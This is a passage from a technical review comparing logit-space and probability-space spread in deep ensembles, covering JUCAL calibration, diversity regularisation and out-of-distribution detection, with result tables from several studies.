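| 2 | 0.868 | 0.017 | 0.784 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.009 | 0.829 | 0.260 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0007 | 0.820 | 0.380 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

Mutual information now keeps rising with distance instead of vanishing, and the averaged probability tends to the vote share of 0.8. Like any temperature, c₁ has no effect on these limits. If c₂ is above 5, a second member switches to the other class and the limit of the averaged probability falls to 0.6. It cannot fall further, because the member with the mean slope of 1 never switches and the two with larger slopes only become steeper.

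The threshold at 2.5 matters less at moderate distances. With c₂ = 2.4, every member still predicts class 1, so the averaged probability approaches 1 as r grows. But the smallest slope is only 0.04, so at r = 10 that member is still uncertain and the averaged probability is 0.92, compared with 0.999 without stretching.

Heiss and colleagues describe the same reversal for logistic regressions whose slopes differ even slightly. But stretching cannot create disagreement. If all members extrapolate with the same slope and intercept, every member's logit equals the mean, and c₂ has no effect.

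### Results on text and images

For text, Heiss and colleagues used a public collection of predictions from fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The six tasks have two to 14 classes. Each task has a full version and a "mini" version, for which the models were fine-tuned on 10% of the training data.

A greedy search built ensembles of 5 and 50 members from pools of 25 to 125 candidate models, adding at each step the model that most improved the NLL on validation data. JUCAL then used the same validation data to fit c₁ and c₂. The main baseline applied a single temperature to the averaged probabilities. The table gives the test NLL (lower is better), averaged over five random splits.

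| Task | Training data | 5 members, temperature | 5 members, JUCAL | 50 members, temperature | 50 members, JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | Full | 0.0348 | 0.0290 | 0.0331 | 0.0288 |
| DBpedia | Mini | 0.0341 | 0.0326 | 0.0346 | 0.0305 |
| News | Full | 0.1618 | 0.1479 | 0.1510 | 0.1423 |
| News | Mini | 0.2050 | 0.1966 | 0.1964 | 0.1899 |
| SST-2 | Full | 0.1208 | 0.1143 | 0.1130 | 0.1090 |
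| SST-2 | Mini | 0.1472 | 0.1396 | 0.1320 | 0.1309 |
| SetFit | Full | 0.5431 | 0.4965 | 0.5309 | 0.4972 |
| SetFit | Mini | 0.4051 | 0.3684 | 0.3594 | 0.3480 |
| Tweet | Full | 0.5012 | 0.4772 | 0.4758 | 0.4680 |
| Tweet | Mini | 0.5294 | 0.5205 | 0.4979 | 0.4979 |
| IMDB | Full | 0.1018 | 0.1005 | 0.1042 | 0.0983 |
| IMDB | Mini | 0.1314 | 0.1303 | 0.1255 | 0.1257 |

With 50 members, JUCAL reduced the NLL by 13% on the full version of DBpedia, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, and by 2% to 6% on the other full tasks. It did not reduce the NLL on the mini versions of Tweet and IMDB, which concern the sentiment of tweets and film reviews. Five members with JUCAL had a lower NLL than 50 members with temperature scaling on four of the six full tasks, but on only one of the six mini tasks. JUCAL can therefore save computation by allowing a smaller ensemble, depending on the task.

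JUCAL can also change how inputs rank by uncertainty, whereas a temperature applied to the averaged probabilities has almost no effect on this ranking. On the full SetFit task with 50 members, Heiss and colleagues withheld predictions for the least certain inputs and averaged the error rate over all rejection rates. JUCAL lowered this average from 9.8% to 7.6%. It also reduced the average size of the prediction sets needed to include the true class 99% of the time, from 2.65 to 2.23 classes. With five members, neither measure improved on the full IMDB task, and on the mini version of DBpedia the average set size at 99.9% coverage rose slightly, from 1.43 to 1.45 classes.

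These gains do not all come from stretching the logits, since JUCAL also applies its temperature to each member before averaging, while the comparison method applies it afterwards. The fairest test of c₂ compares JUCAL with a version that fits c₁ but fixes c₂ at 1. Heiss and colleagues report that this version came second overall after JUCAL, though it did badly on ECE. JUCAL's ECE was at least as good as this version's in all 24 text comparisons and in six image comparisons.

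The image experiments used ensembles of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and three variants of MNIST, with ten random splits each. The paper reports that, across text and images, the alternatives rarely significantly outperformed JUCAL on any measure.

All of these tests used held-out examples from the same dataset as the training examples. The AUROC figures measure how well the ensemble separates each class from the others. Heiss and colleagues report no test on real OOD inputs, and their only evidence about predictions far from the training data comes from synthetic problems.

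### Can familiar data determine the right amount of stretching?

The calibration data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they contain few inputs on which the members disagree because the training set lacked similar examples. The NLL can still guide the choice of c₂ if the ensemble is overconfident on the rarer inputs in the calibration data, since a larger c₂ then lowers the NLL. The method assumes that the value suited to these rarer inputs also suits inputs much farther from the training data.

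Two values of c₂ can fit the calibration data almost equally well but give very different predictions for distant inputs. In the five-member example, suppose no calibration input is farther away than r = 1, and the unstretched ensemble gives the correct probabilities there. Choosing c₂ = 3 would change the prediction at r = 1 from 0.727 to 0.702 and increase the expected NLL by about 0.0015. In the text experiments, the 95% margin of error for JUCAL's NLL with 50 members was larger than that increase on most tasks. At r = 10, however, the same choice changes the prediction from 0.999 to 0.820.

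Kristiadi and colleagues raised the same problem for their Laplace approximation, in which the prior variance controls the spread far from the data. They considered validation likelihood alone inadequate for choosing this variance, because the validation points are all close to the training data, so they added a term that rewards uncertainty on images of random noise.

The paper on the cubic variance compares both ways of choosing the scale. It reports each result as FPR95 averaged over five OOD datasets, but does not specify which class is positive.

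| Training data | Laplace approximation alone | Cubic term tuned on familiar data | Cubic term tuned with noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| SVHN | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

Tuning with familiar data alone was almost sufficient for MNIST but gave practically no benefit for CIFAR-10. Tuning with noise images helped on every dataset but slightly worsened calibration on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this trade-off to OOD images that lie close to the training data, because one scale factor per layer cannot produce a large variance for these images and a small one for the familiar images near them.

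JUCAL could use a similar extra term, but unlike the scale of the cubic variance, its c₂ has a large effect only where the members already disagree. This means c₂ could stretch the logit spread strongly on an unfamiliar input close to the training data while barely changing it on neighbouring inputs. Experiments would have to show whether real ensembles disagree enough on such inputs. Heiss and colleagues caution that JUCAL has no formal guarantees under extreme shifts, and they list the fairly large calibration sets in their experiments as a limitation.

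### Training members to disagree

If the members disagree too little, one can reward disagreement during training. This is risky on the training examples, because good members should agree there. Suppose two members each give the true class a probability of 0.99. Lowering one of these probabilities to 0.5 makes the members more diverse, but it raises the loss of their averaged prediction from 0.01 to 0.29.

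Abe and colleagues found this effect in a study of nearly 600 ensembles. Training members to make more diverse predictions, with some loss of individual performance, improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging diversity often did no harm in large networks. These networks usually fit their training examples with high confidence, which limits how much they can usefully disagree.

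Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, avoid changing the predictions on training images directly by rewarding disagreement on images of random noise. For each noise image, their method scales every member's logit vector to length one, and places these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Y. It then adds a reward to the training objective:

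reward = ln det(YᵀY)

For two members whose logit vectors form an angle θ, the determinant is 1 − cos² θ. It is largest when the vectors are at right angles and zero when they point in the same or opposite directions. With ten classes, for example, members can get the full reward by each giving a high logit to a different class.

The reward does not guarantee a large logit diversity. Because the method scales every vector to length one, the logits (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) get the same reward as (10, 0) and (0, 10), although both members of the first pair are unsure. The angle also depends on constants added to all of a member's logits. Two members with logits of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but adding 2 to both of the second member's logits reduces the angle to about 27 degrees without changing that member's prediction.

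Mehrtens and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with five-member ensembles of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They compared separately trained networks with two designs that need fewer resources, in which the members share either the lower layers or nearly all of their weights. The table gives the results at the strongest level of image corruption, averaged over three runs.

| Ensemble | Accuracy, no reward | Accuracy, with reward | ECE, no reward | ECE, with reward |
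|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 54.3% | 57.9% | 0.170 | 0.134 |
| Shared lower layers | 52.3% | 54.5% | 0.234 | 0.213 |
| Nearly all weights shared | 51.2% | 54.5% | 0.285 | 0.175 |

The reward improved predictions on corrupted images while changing accuracy on the original images by at most 0.3 percentage points. An older method rewards members for distributing probability differently among the wrong classes for each training image. It improved accuracy less but had a lower ECE on corrupted images in all three designs.

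The ECE figures are optimistic for both methods because Mehrtens and colleagues first fitted a separate temperature for each level of corruption on labelled test images, which are not available when a shift is unexpected. The accuracy gains do not depend on this step, but they come from a network with roughly 270,000 parameters, and Abe and colleagues found that diversity was harmful in much larger networks.

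## Which spread detects out-of-distribution inputs better?

Published experiments do not establish which spread detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs better. In deep ensembles, mutual information (MI), the standard measure of probability diversity, often detects OOD images less well than scores based on the uncertainty of each member's prediction. Three scores computed from logits outperformed MI in most tests on Bayesian neural networks. However, these scores measure the spread of the logits relative to their mean, so a fall in the mean alone can change them. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the variance of centred logits with MI in a deep ensemble.

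### Mutual information on ImageNet

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five ResNet-50 image classifiers on 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested the ensemble on nine out-of-distribution datasets, including other ImageNet classes, photographs of plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise.

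MI is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members, and they compared it with each of these entropies. They also tested the energy score, −ln Σ exp(z_k), which is high when no logit is large. The table gives averages over the nine datasets. The paper does not state which class is positive for FPR95, but lower is better either way.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
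| Entropy, single network | 85.98% | 62.12% |
| Energy, single network | 88.56% | 47.71% |
| MI, ensemble | 83.46% | 78.84% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction, ensemble | 88.21% | 57.97% |
| Average entropy, ensemble | 88.07% | 57.48% |
| Average energy, ensemble | 90.16% | 43.38% |

MI did worse than the entropy of a single network, although it needs five networks. Among the datasets with new but ordinary classes, the gap was widest on iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), where FPR95 was 90.05% for MI and 59.22% for a single network's entropy.

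Xia and Bouganis attribute the result to the members' own uncertainty. MI is high only when members disagree confidently. If one of two members gives class 1 a probability of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.7, they predict different classes, but MI is only 0.08 because each member's entropy is 0.61 and the averaged prediction's entropy is 0.69, the maximum. With probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, MI is 0.49. On most of the OOD datasets, the members were individually unsure, which made average entropy a good detector and limited how high MI could be.

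Saturation hides disagreement between confident members, but this problem arises when members are unsure, which is when the softmax compresses their differences least. With two classes, unsure members all have margins near zero, so their logit diversity is low too. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect logit diversity to do better than MI on these images. The argument is weaker with 200 classes, because members can be unsure between a few classes and still have very different logits for the rest.

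Xia and Bouganis also found that among images with the same average entropy, MI was similar for familiar and OOD images, though slightly higher for textures. MI varied much less from image to image than average entropy did. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the sum of MI and average entropy, so it mostly follows average entropy.

The exception was ImageNet-O, where MI did best. Its images were chosen because a trained ResNet classifies them confidently and wrongly. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on these images, so their disagreement produced a high MI. They point to a similar result in machine translation, where disagreement between models reveals overconfident outputs that copy the input instead of translating it.

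### Averaging detectors instead of measuring disagreement

Ensembles detect OOD images better than single networks, even if disagreement contributes little. To explain this, Xia and Bouganis treat each member as a separate detector that makes its own mistakes. Suppose two detectors see an OOD image and give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being OOD. Their log losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The average of their probabilities is 0.6, which has a log loss of 0.51. Averaging the probabilities never gives a higher log loss than the detectors' average loss, and it helps most when the detectors make mistakes on different images.

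This explanation suggests taking the score that works best for a single network and averaging it over the ensemble members. Average energy had the best overall results, although its AUROC was slightly lower than MI's on the ImageNet classes closest to the training classes (77.60% against 77.94%). The choice of score mattered more than using an ensemble. Replacing entropy with energy in a single network raised the mean AUROC by 2.6 percentage points, and averaging energy over five networks added another 1.6.

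Average energy is computed from the logits but doesn't measure how much they differ between members. For example, two members with energies of −8 and −12 have the same average energy as two members with energies of −10. Adding a constant to all of one member's logits also changes the average energy, as it does Raina's scores.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that confidence-based scores confuse uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. Some familiar images are hard to classify, and some unfamiliar ones resemble a single training class. Average FPR95 was above 60% for the maximum probability, the maximum logit, energy and entropy, so most OOD inputs were accepted as familiar.

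### Disagreement between equally unsure members

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement contains information beyond the members' own uncertainty. They measured the uncertainty of a set of probabilities as 1 − Σ p_k², which is zero for a certain prediction. For an ensemble,

uncertainty of the averaged prediction = average uncertainty of the members + class variance.

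For example, if two members give class 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. Adding the class variance of 0.08 gives 0.42, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction.

If unfamiliar data caused extra disagreement, the class variance would be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones with the same average uncertainty. Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR10 and three trained on ImageNet. Their main examples compare CIFAR10 with CINIC10 for wide residual networks, and ImageNet with ImageNetV2 for AlexNets, an older and less accurate design.

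Class variance was higher on the shifted images overall. But among images with the same average uncertainty, the distributions of class variance for familiar and shifted data were almost identical. Across all tests, the differences in expected variance were a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both. The ensemble members disagreed more on shifted data because they were individually uncertain about more of the images.

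These shifts are mild compared with those in most OOD benchmarks. CINIC10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR10, with shrunken images from ImageNet. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure. The tests also included images with added noise, blur or fog, some of them heavily altered, but every image belonged to a training class. The results therefore provide little evidence about inputs from new classes, such as a car shown to an animal classifier. Xia and Bouganis included new classes in a similar comparison and found much the same for MI.

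Class variance can still detect shifted data on its own, since it rises on such data, but the finding implies that it adds little to a detector that already uses the members' average uncertainty. Abe and colleagues did not examine logit diversity, which can differ greatly between two images even if every member is almost certain of both.

Under the Brier score, class variance equals the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction, whatever the true label is, so it measures how much ensembling reduces the loss on each image. Abe and colleagues compared this improvement, image by image, with the improvement from replacing a small network with a single larger one about as accurate as the ensemble. The two were strongly correlated on both familiar and shifted images. High class variance may therefore mark an image that a small network handles badly, whether or not the image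 is unfamiliar.

### Where mutual information does better

Results on smaller datasets are more favourable to MI. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared MI with the entropy of the averaged prediction, using ensembles of five networks for CIFAR and three for ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC figures.

| Training data | OOD data | Network | Entropy of the averaged prediction | MI |
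|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 97.73% | 97.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 92.13% | 91.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 90.06% | 90.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 82.95% | 82.82% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | ResNet-50 | 51.19% | 55.46% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 51.83% | 57.98% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | VGG-16 | 51.89% | 56.56% |

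On CIFAR-10, MI performed about as well as entropy and beat the entropy of a single network on all three OOD datasets. MI also did better on ImageNet-O, which agrees with Xia and Bouganis, but its AUROC was not far above chance. On two of the three ImageNet designs, a single network did better than MI when Mukhoti and colleagues scored each image by how common its internal features are in the training data.

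According to Mukhoti and colleagues, entropy does so well on standard benchmarks because those datasets contain few ambiguous images. Entropy is high for unfamiliar inputs but also for ambiguous familiar ones, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, so ambiguous images can be mistaken for out-of-distribution inputs and lower the AUROC. If the members agree that a digit is ambiguous, its entropy is high but its MI is low, so MI should have an advantage where ambiguity is common.

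They tested this in active learning, where the model repeatedly chooses which images people should label next. On ordinary handwritten digits, an ensemble of three networks needed 155 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy when it chose by MI, and 185 when it chose by entropy. Choosing by MI also worked better when the pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one, because the ensemble using entropy kept selecting ambiguous images from which the networks learned little. The experiment supports the argument but doesn't test OOD detection.

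The advantage over confidence is clearer on hospital data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) used an ensemble of five networks to distinguish newborns from the intensive-care patients in its training data, based on 44 features. The AUROC was 75.2% for MI, 75.0% for a score based on the variance of the probabilities, and 70.1% for confidence. These figures come from a single trained ensemble, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

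The same experiment shows that average scores can be a misleading way to judge a detector. On average, the variance-based score was 2.72 times higher for newborns than for intensive-care patients, while MI was 2.32 times higher. But the variance-based score had a slightly lower AUROC, because the scores within each group varied so much.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared three measures of disagreement between probabilities: MI, class variance, and the average gap between each member's highest probability and the probability it gives to the ensemble's predicted class. This gap is zero whenever all members predict the same class, however much their confidence differs. They trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over three runs.

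| OOD data | MI | Class variance | Gap to the ensemble's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
| Places365 | 85.6% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| SVHN | 87.2% | 86.8% | 77.6% |

MI did best on every dataset, though its lead over class variance was small. The gap did much worse, which shows that differences in confidence between members that agree on the class help to detect OOD images. On these images, the members had evidently not reached the limit in which only the vote share matters. Hofman and colleagues warn that MI's lead may depend on the type of shift, and they tested no measure of logit spread.

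### Using mutual information to refer thyroid scans

A system can also use MI to decide when to withhold a prediction. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) trained five networks to classify thyroid nodules as benign or malignant. The system first sends images with high MI to a radiologist. For the rest, it suggests no biopsy if the averaged probability of cancer is low, recommends a biopsy if it is high, and otherwise sends the image to a radiologist.

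The system referred 31.1% of 5,000 images from the development dataset to a radiologist, recommended a biopsy for 60.0%, and suggested no biopsy for 8.9%. The evaluation had five rounds, each with separate training and test images. The system suggested no biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 malignant images (0.39%).

However, other scores ranked the system's mistakes better. For each score, the table gives the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all acceptance rates, and the outcomes when that score replaces MI in the referral rule.

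| Score | Average error rate | Images referred | Malignant images with no biopsy suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 4.5% | 31.1% | 0.39% |
| Variance of the probabilities | 3.6% | 30.0% | 0.22% |
| Confidence of the averaged prediction | 3.1% | 32.3% | 0.14% |

Sadib and colleagues kept MI as the main score because it represents disagreement, even though it was the worst score for ranking errors. Hofman and colleagues offer a reason for this result by proving that inputs are best rejected in order of expected loss, which includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If all members agree that a scan is ambiguous, its MI is low, but an error is still likely. MI's poor ranking of errors is therefore weak evidence against it as an OOD detector.

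Sadib and colleagues' second dataset offers more relevant evidence. They chose a threshold that let about half of the original images pass the MI check, then applied it unchanged to 614 images from another source. Only 20.5% passed, so MI rose under the shift. After the checks on probability, the system sent 83.7% of the images to a radiologist. This caution was appropriate, since the ensemble's AUROC for separating malignant from benign nodules had dropped from 0.938 to 0.787. But they applied only the MI rule to this dataset, and a rule based on confidence might have been as cautious.

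### Three scores computed from logits

The main evidence for using logits comes from Raina. The scores start from the class that the averaged prediction favours. Let a_m be member m's raw logit for that class, with a tiny positive number such as 10⁻¹⁵ replacing any value that is zero or negative. Each member then receives a weight

w_m = a_m / Σ_j a_j,

and the three scores are

disagreement score = 1 / Σ_m w_m²

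weight entropy = −Σ_m w_m ln w_m

log-logit deviation = sample standard deviation of ln a_m.

If all M members have the same logit, each weight is 1/M, the disagreement score is M, the weight entropy is ln M and the log-logit deviation is 0. If one member's logit is much larger than the others, the disagreement score approaches 1 and the weight entropy approaches 0. A lower disagreement score therefore means more disagreement, despite the name. The formula comes from importance sampling, a method of estimating averages from weighted samples, where it measures how many samples effectively contribute.

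Raina tested the scores with 500 samples from Bayesian neural networks whose weights follow independent normal distributions. The MNIST model was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and the CIFAR10 model was a ResNet-34 with a prior based on weights trained on ImageNet. Each test used 5,000 familiar images and 5,000 OOD images. The next table gives the AUROC.

| Training data | OOD data | MI | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Disagreement score | Weight entropy | Log-logit deviation |
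|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 95.81% | 98.77% | 98.14% | 98.16% | 98.01% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96.00% | 99.82% | 99.39% | 99.37% | 99.26% |
| MNIST | KMNIST | 97.32% | 97.29% | 97.80% | 97.81% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 95.41% | 96.00% | 95.89% | 95.95% | 95.98% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 94.77% | 96.65% | 96.84% | 96.83% | 96.83% |
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 89.79% | 90.30% | 89.76% | 89.76% | 89.76% |
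| CIFAR10 | Places365 | 93.69% | 94.51% | 95.28% | 95.28% | 95.28% |
| CIFAR10 | Textures | 93.86% | 94.90% | 95.02% | 95.02% | 95.02% |

Omniglot contains characters from 50 alphabets, KMNIST contains Japanese characters, and notMNIST contains letters in various fonts. The logit scores beat MI on every dataset except CIFAR100, where the difference was negligible. Entropy and the disagreement score had the same average AUROC over the eight datasets, 96.0%.

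The differences are larger for FNR95, the share of OOD images that pass as familiar at the 95% threshold.

| Training data | OOD data | MI | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Disagreement score | Weight entropy | Log-logit deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 28.58% | 5.96% | 8.74% | 9.40% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 18.54% | 0.50% | 1.30% | 1.60% | 2.06% |
| MNIST | KMNIST | 14.98% | 15.58% | 11.72% | 11.94% | 12.82% |
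| MNIST | notMNIST | 24.76% | 22.08% | 22.44% | 22.68% | 22.38% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 33.58% | 21.56% | 16.08% | 16.10% | 16.14% |
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 53.50% | 50.72% | 44.38% | 44.46% | 44.60% |
| CIFAR10 | Places365 | 41.90% | 36.94% | 25.70% | 25.70% | 25.70% |
| CIFAR10 | Textures | 43.80% | 37.06% | 34.00% | 34.10% | 34.00% |

The disagreement score had a lower FNR95 than MI on all eight datasets, and a lower FNR95 than entropy on all four datasets for CIFAR10. Raina attributes MI's weakness at this threshold to its long tail.

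These results may not extend to deep ensembles, whose members tend to vary more than models sampled around one set of weights. For CIFAR10, Raina also multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 to get more variation, so much of the spread on that dataset may come from noise that training did not produce.

Logit diversity differs from MI in both its formula and the quantity it measures, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference caused the improvement. Applying the logit diversity formula to the members' probabilities would test the effect of the softmax more directly. Raina plots both versions for MNIST and FashionMNIST, but the results tables include only the logit version.

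### What the disagreement score measures

The disagreement score has a simpler form. Substituting the weights gives

1 / Σ w_m² = (Σ a_m)² / Σ a_m².

If ā is the mean of the logits a_m and s their standard deviation (dividing by M), then Σ a_m = Mā and Σ a_m² = M(ā² + s²). Hence

disagreement score = M²ā² / (M(ā² + s²)) = M / (1 + CV²), where CV = s/ā.

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. With 500 samples, the score is 495 for a CV of 0.1 and 250 for a CV of 1. The score therefore measures relative spread, which can differ considerably from logit diversity.

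The next table shows this for three members and two classes. Every member has a logit of 0 for the second class, so its first-class logit is also its margin.

| First-class logits | Logit diversity | CV | Disagreement score | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 2.98 | 0.00002 |
| 18, 20, 22 | 1.63 | 0.08 | 2.98 | below 0.0000001 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 2.79 | 0.016 |
| 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 2.88 | 0.009 |

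Doubling the logits in the first row doubles logit diversity but leaves the disagreement score unchanged. Lowering all three logits by 7 leaves logit diversity at 0.82 but reduces the disagreement score, as if the members disagreed more. In the last row, the logits are half as far apart as in the first, but the disagreement score is still lower because the mean has fallen even further.

The disagreement score therefore does not grow with distance when each member's logits are proportional to distance. If five members' logits for the predicted class have the earlier slopes of 0.6 to 1.4, the score is 4.63 at every distance, while logit diversity keeps growing. On real unfamiliar images, the top logit tends to fall, so the disagreement score can respond even if the spread shrinks.

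Raina's other two scores also stay the same when all logits grow by the same factor. When the CV is small, the weight entropy is approximately ln M − CV²/2 and the log-logit deviation is approximately CV. All three scores then rank images in almost the same order, which would explain their nearly identical results on CIFAR10.

The disagreement score and the log-logit deviation can differ when a logit is zero or negative. Suppose 499 of 500 samples have a logit of 10 and the other has a negative logit, which is replaced with 10⁻¹⁵. The disagreement score only falls from 500 to 499, but the log-logit deviation rises from 0 to 1.65 because the logarithm of 10⁻¹⁵ is about −34.5. A single sample can therefore dominate the log-logit deviation, and the result depends on an arbitrary replacement value.

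The enlarged noise in the CIFAR10 network allows a further calculation. Assume that all the variation comes from the last layer, that every weight there has the same standard deviation σ, and that there is no bias. If the feature vector h makes an angle θ with the predicted class's mean weight vector μ, the logits have

mean = ‖μ‖ ‖h‖ cos θ and standard deviation = σ‖h‖,

so that CV = σ / (‖μ‖ cos θ).

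The length of the features cancels, so for a given predicted class the score depends only on the angle between the features and the class's weights. A single network could compute this without sampling. The absolute spread σ‖h‖ would be lower for unfamiliar images with smaller features, so logit diversity would rank those images as more familiar. Real posteriors do not meet these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows that relative spread can work well even when absolute spread works poorly.

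### Detecting unfamiliar images without any spread

The mean logits alone can detect OOD inputs well. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, averaged the logits over 500 posterior samples and scored each image by its largest mean logit, with a low score indicating an OOD image. This score ignores disagreement between the samples. The table gives its AUROC for each training set, averaged over four OOD datasets.

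| Score | MNIST, 1,000 images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 90.39% | 68.66% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 91.78% | 91.21% |
| Largest mean logit | 93.52% | 92.58% |

A fifth of the images in the training sets are held out for validation. The best score on MNIST, 93.83%, comes from comparing an image's mean logits with those of the nearest training images, a method that also ignores the spread.

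Averaging still helped on MNIST. The largest logit of an ordinary network had an AUROC of 50.43% there, about chance, although that network was also less accurate. On CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network started from weights trained on ImageNet, its largest logit had an AUROC of 90.69%.

Raina and Schmah attribute MI's poor result on CIFAR-10 to the prior over the weights, a single normal distribution for each weight. With a more flexible prior on MNIST, MI's performance came much closer to that of entropy. A weak MI score may therefore reflect how the members were sampled. If logits beat MI in one kind of Bayesian network, that does not show they would beat it in a deep ensemble.

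The study did not include Raina's disagreement score, so it cannot show whether relative spread improves detection beyond what the mean achieves alone. It shows that a detector can beat MI without measuring spread. Since the disagreement score also depends on the mean, its lead over MI is not clear evidence that logit spread detects unfamiliar images.

### The missing comparison

None of the closest experiments fully compares centred logit variance with MI. Kobayashi and colleagues tested the variance of raw outputs, but their networks had no softmax, so they had no MI to compare it with.

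Gruber and Buettner compared Bregman information only with confidence. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes Bregman information as a measure of variability in logit space, but it cannot replace logit variance because it is close to zero when confident members agree on the class. Gillis and colleagues compute their score from probabilities.

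A fair test would compute centred logit variance and MI from one set of separately trained networks, on several kinds of shift. It would also need a baseline using only the mean margin, since smaller margins can raise MI and relative spread even if the members' logits are no further apart. Comparing familiar and OOD images with the same mean margin, much as Abe and colleagues did with average uncertainty, would show whether the spread itself helps tell them apart.

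## Does either spread measure epistemic uncertainty?

Neither spread measures epistemic uncertainty in general. Both measure how differently the members extrapolate, and much of that difference comes from random choices made during training. With enough data and a suitable model, an ensemble's mutual information (MI) can approximate the uncertainty that a Bayesian analysis would give. These conditions tend to fail on inputs unlike the training data, where an estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be most useful.

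### Should uncertainty grow with distance?

Researchers have long expected epistemic uncertainty to rise with distance from the training data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) reported that it fell as the training set grew and rose considerably on test images far from that set. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) made this a requirement, calling a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training examples, under a metric suited to the data. For sentences, that metric would measure distance in meaning rather than in spelling. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) uses a similar definition and scores a model by the share of sampled directions in which uncertainty rises away from the nearest training point.

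Liu and colleagues justify the requirement with a worst-case argument. Outside the training domain, the model has no information about the labels, so they assume the label distribution that gives the prediction the highest expected loss. With two classes and the Brier score, a prediction of 0.99 for class 1 has a loss of 1.96 if the label is class 2. A prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 whatever the label is, which is the lowest possible worst-case loss. The best strategy is therefore to use the model's predictions inside the domain and give every class the same probability outside it, which requires knowing how far an input is from the domain.

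In a footnote, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy is conservative, because real labels are seldom adversarial. For example, a classifier trained on ordinary trucks but no pickups should still rate a pickup as more likely to be a truck than a frog. The argument also concerns the averaged prediction and doesn't require the ensemble's members to disagree. If every member predicts 0.5 far from the data, the ensemble follows the strategy, but its logit diversity and probability diversity are both zero.

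### Two directions away from the data

The thought experiments of Heiss and colleagues, described earlier, show why distance from the training data alone is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty in classification. A component heated far beyond the training range will almost certainly fail, but the label is uncertain for an input that lies equally far away at right angles to a known trend.

Suppose five members' margins have slopes of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 along the trend, as in the earlier example, and slopes of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 at right angles to the trend.

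| Direction | Distance r | Logit diversity | Probability diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the trend | 5 | 1.41 | 0.017 |
| Along the trend | 10 | 2.83 | 0.001 |
| At right angles | 5 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| At right angles | 10 | 2.83 | 0.39 |

Logit diversity is the same along the trend and at right angles to it. Along the trend, it is a misleading measure of doubt about whether the component will fail, while probability diversity, which vanishes, is accurate. At right angles to the trend, uncertainty should grow, and both spreads do.

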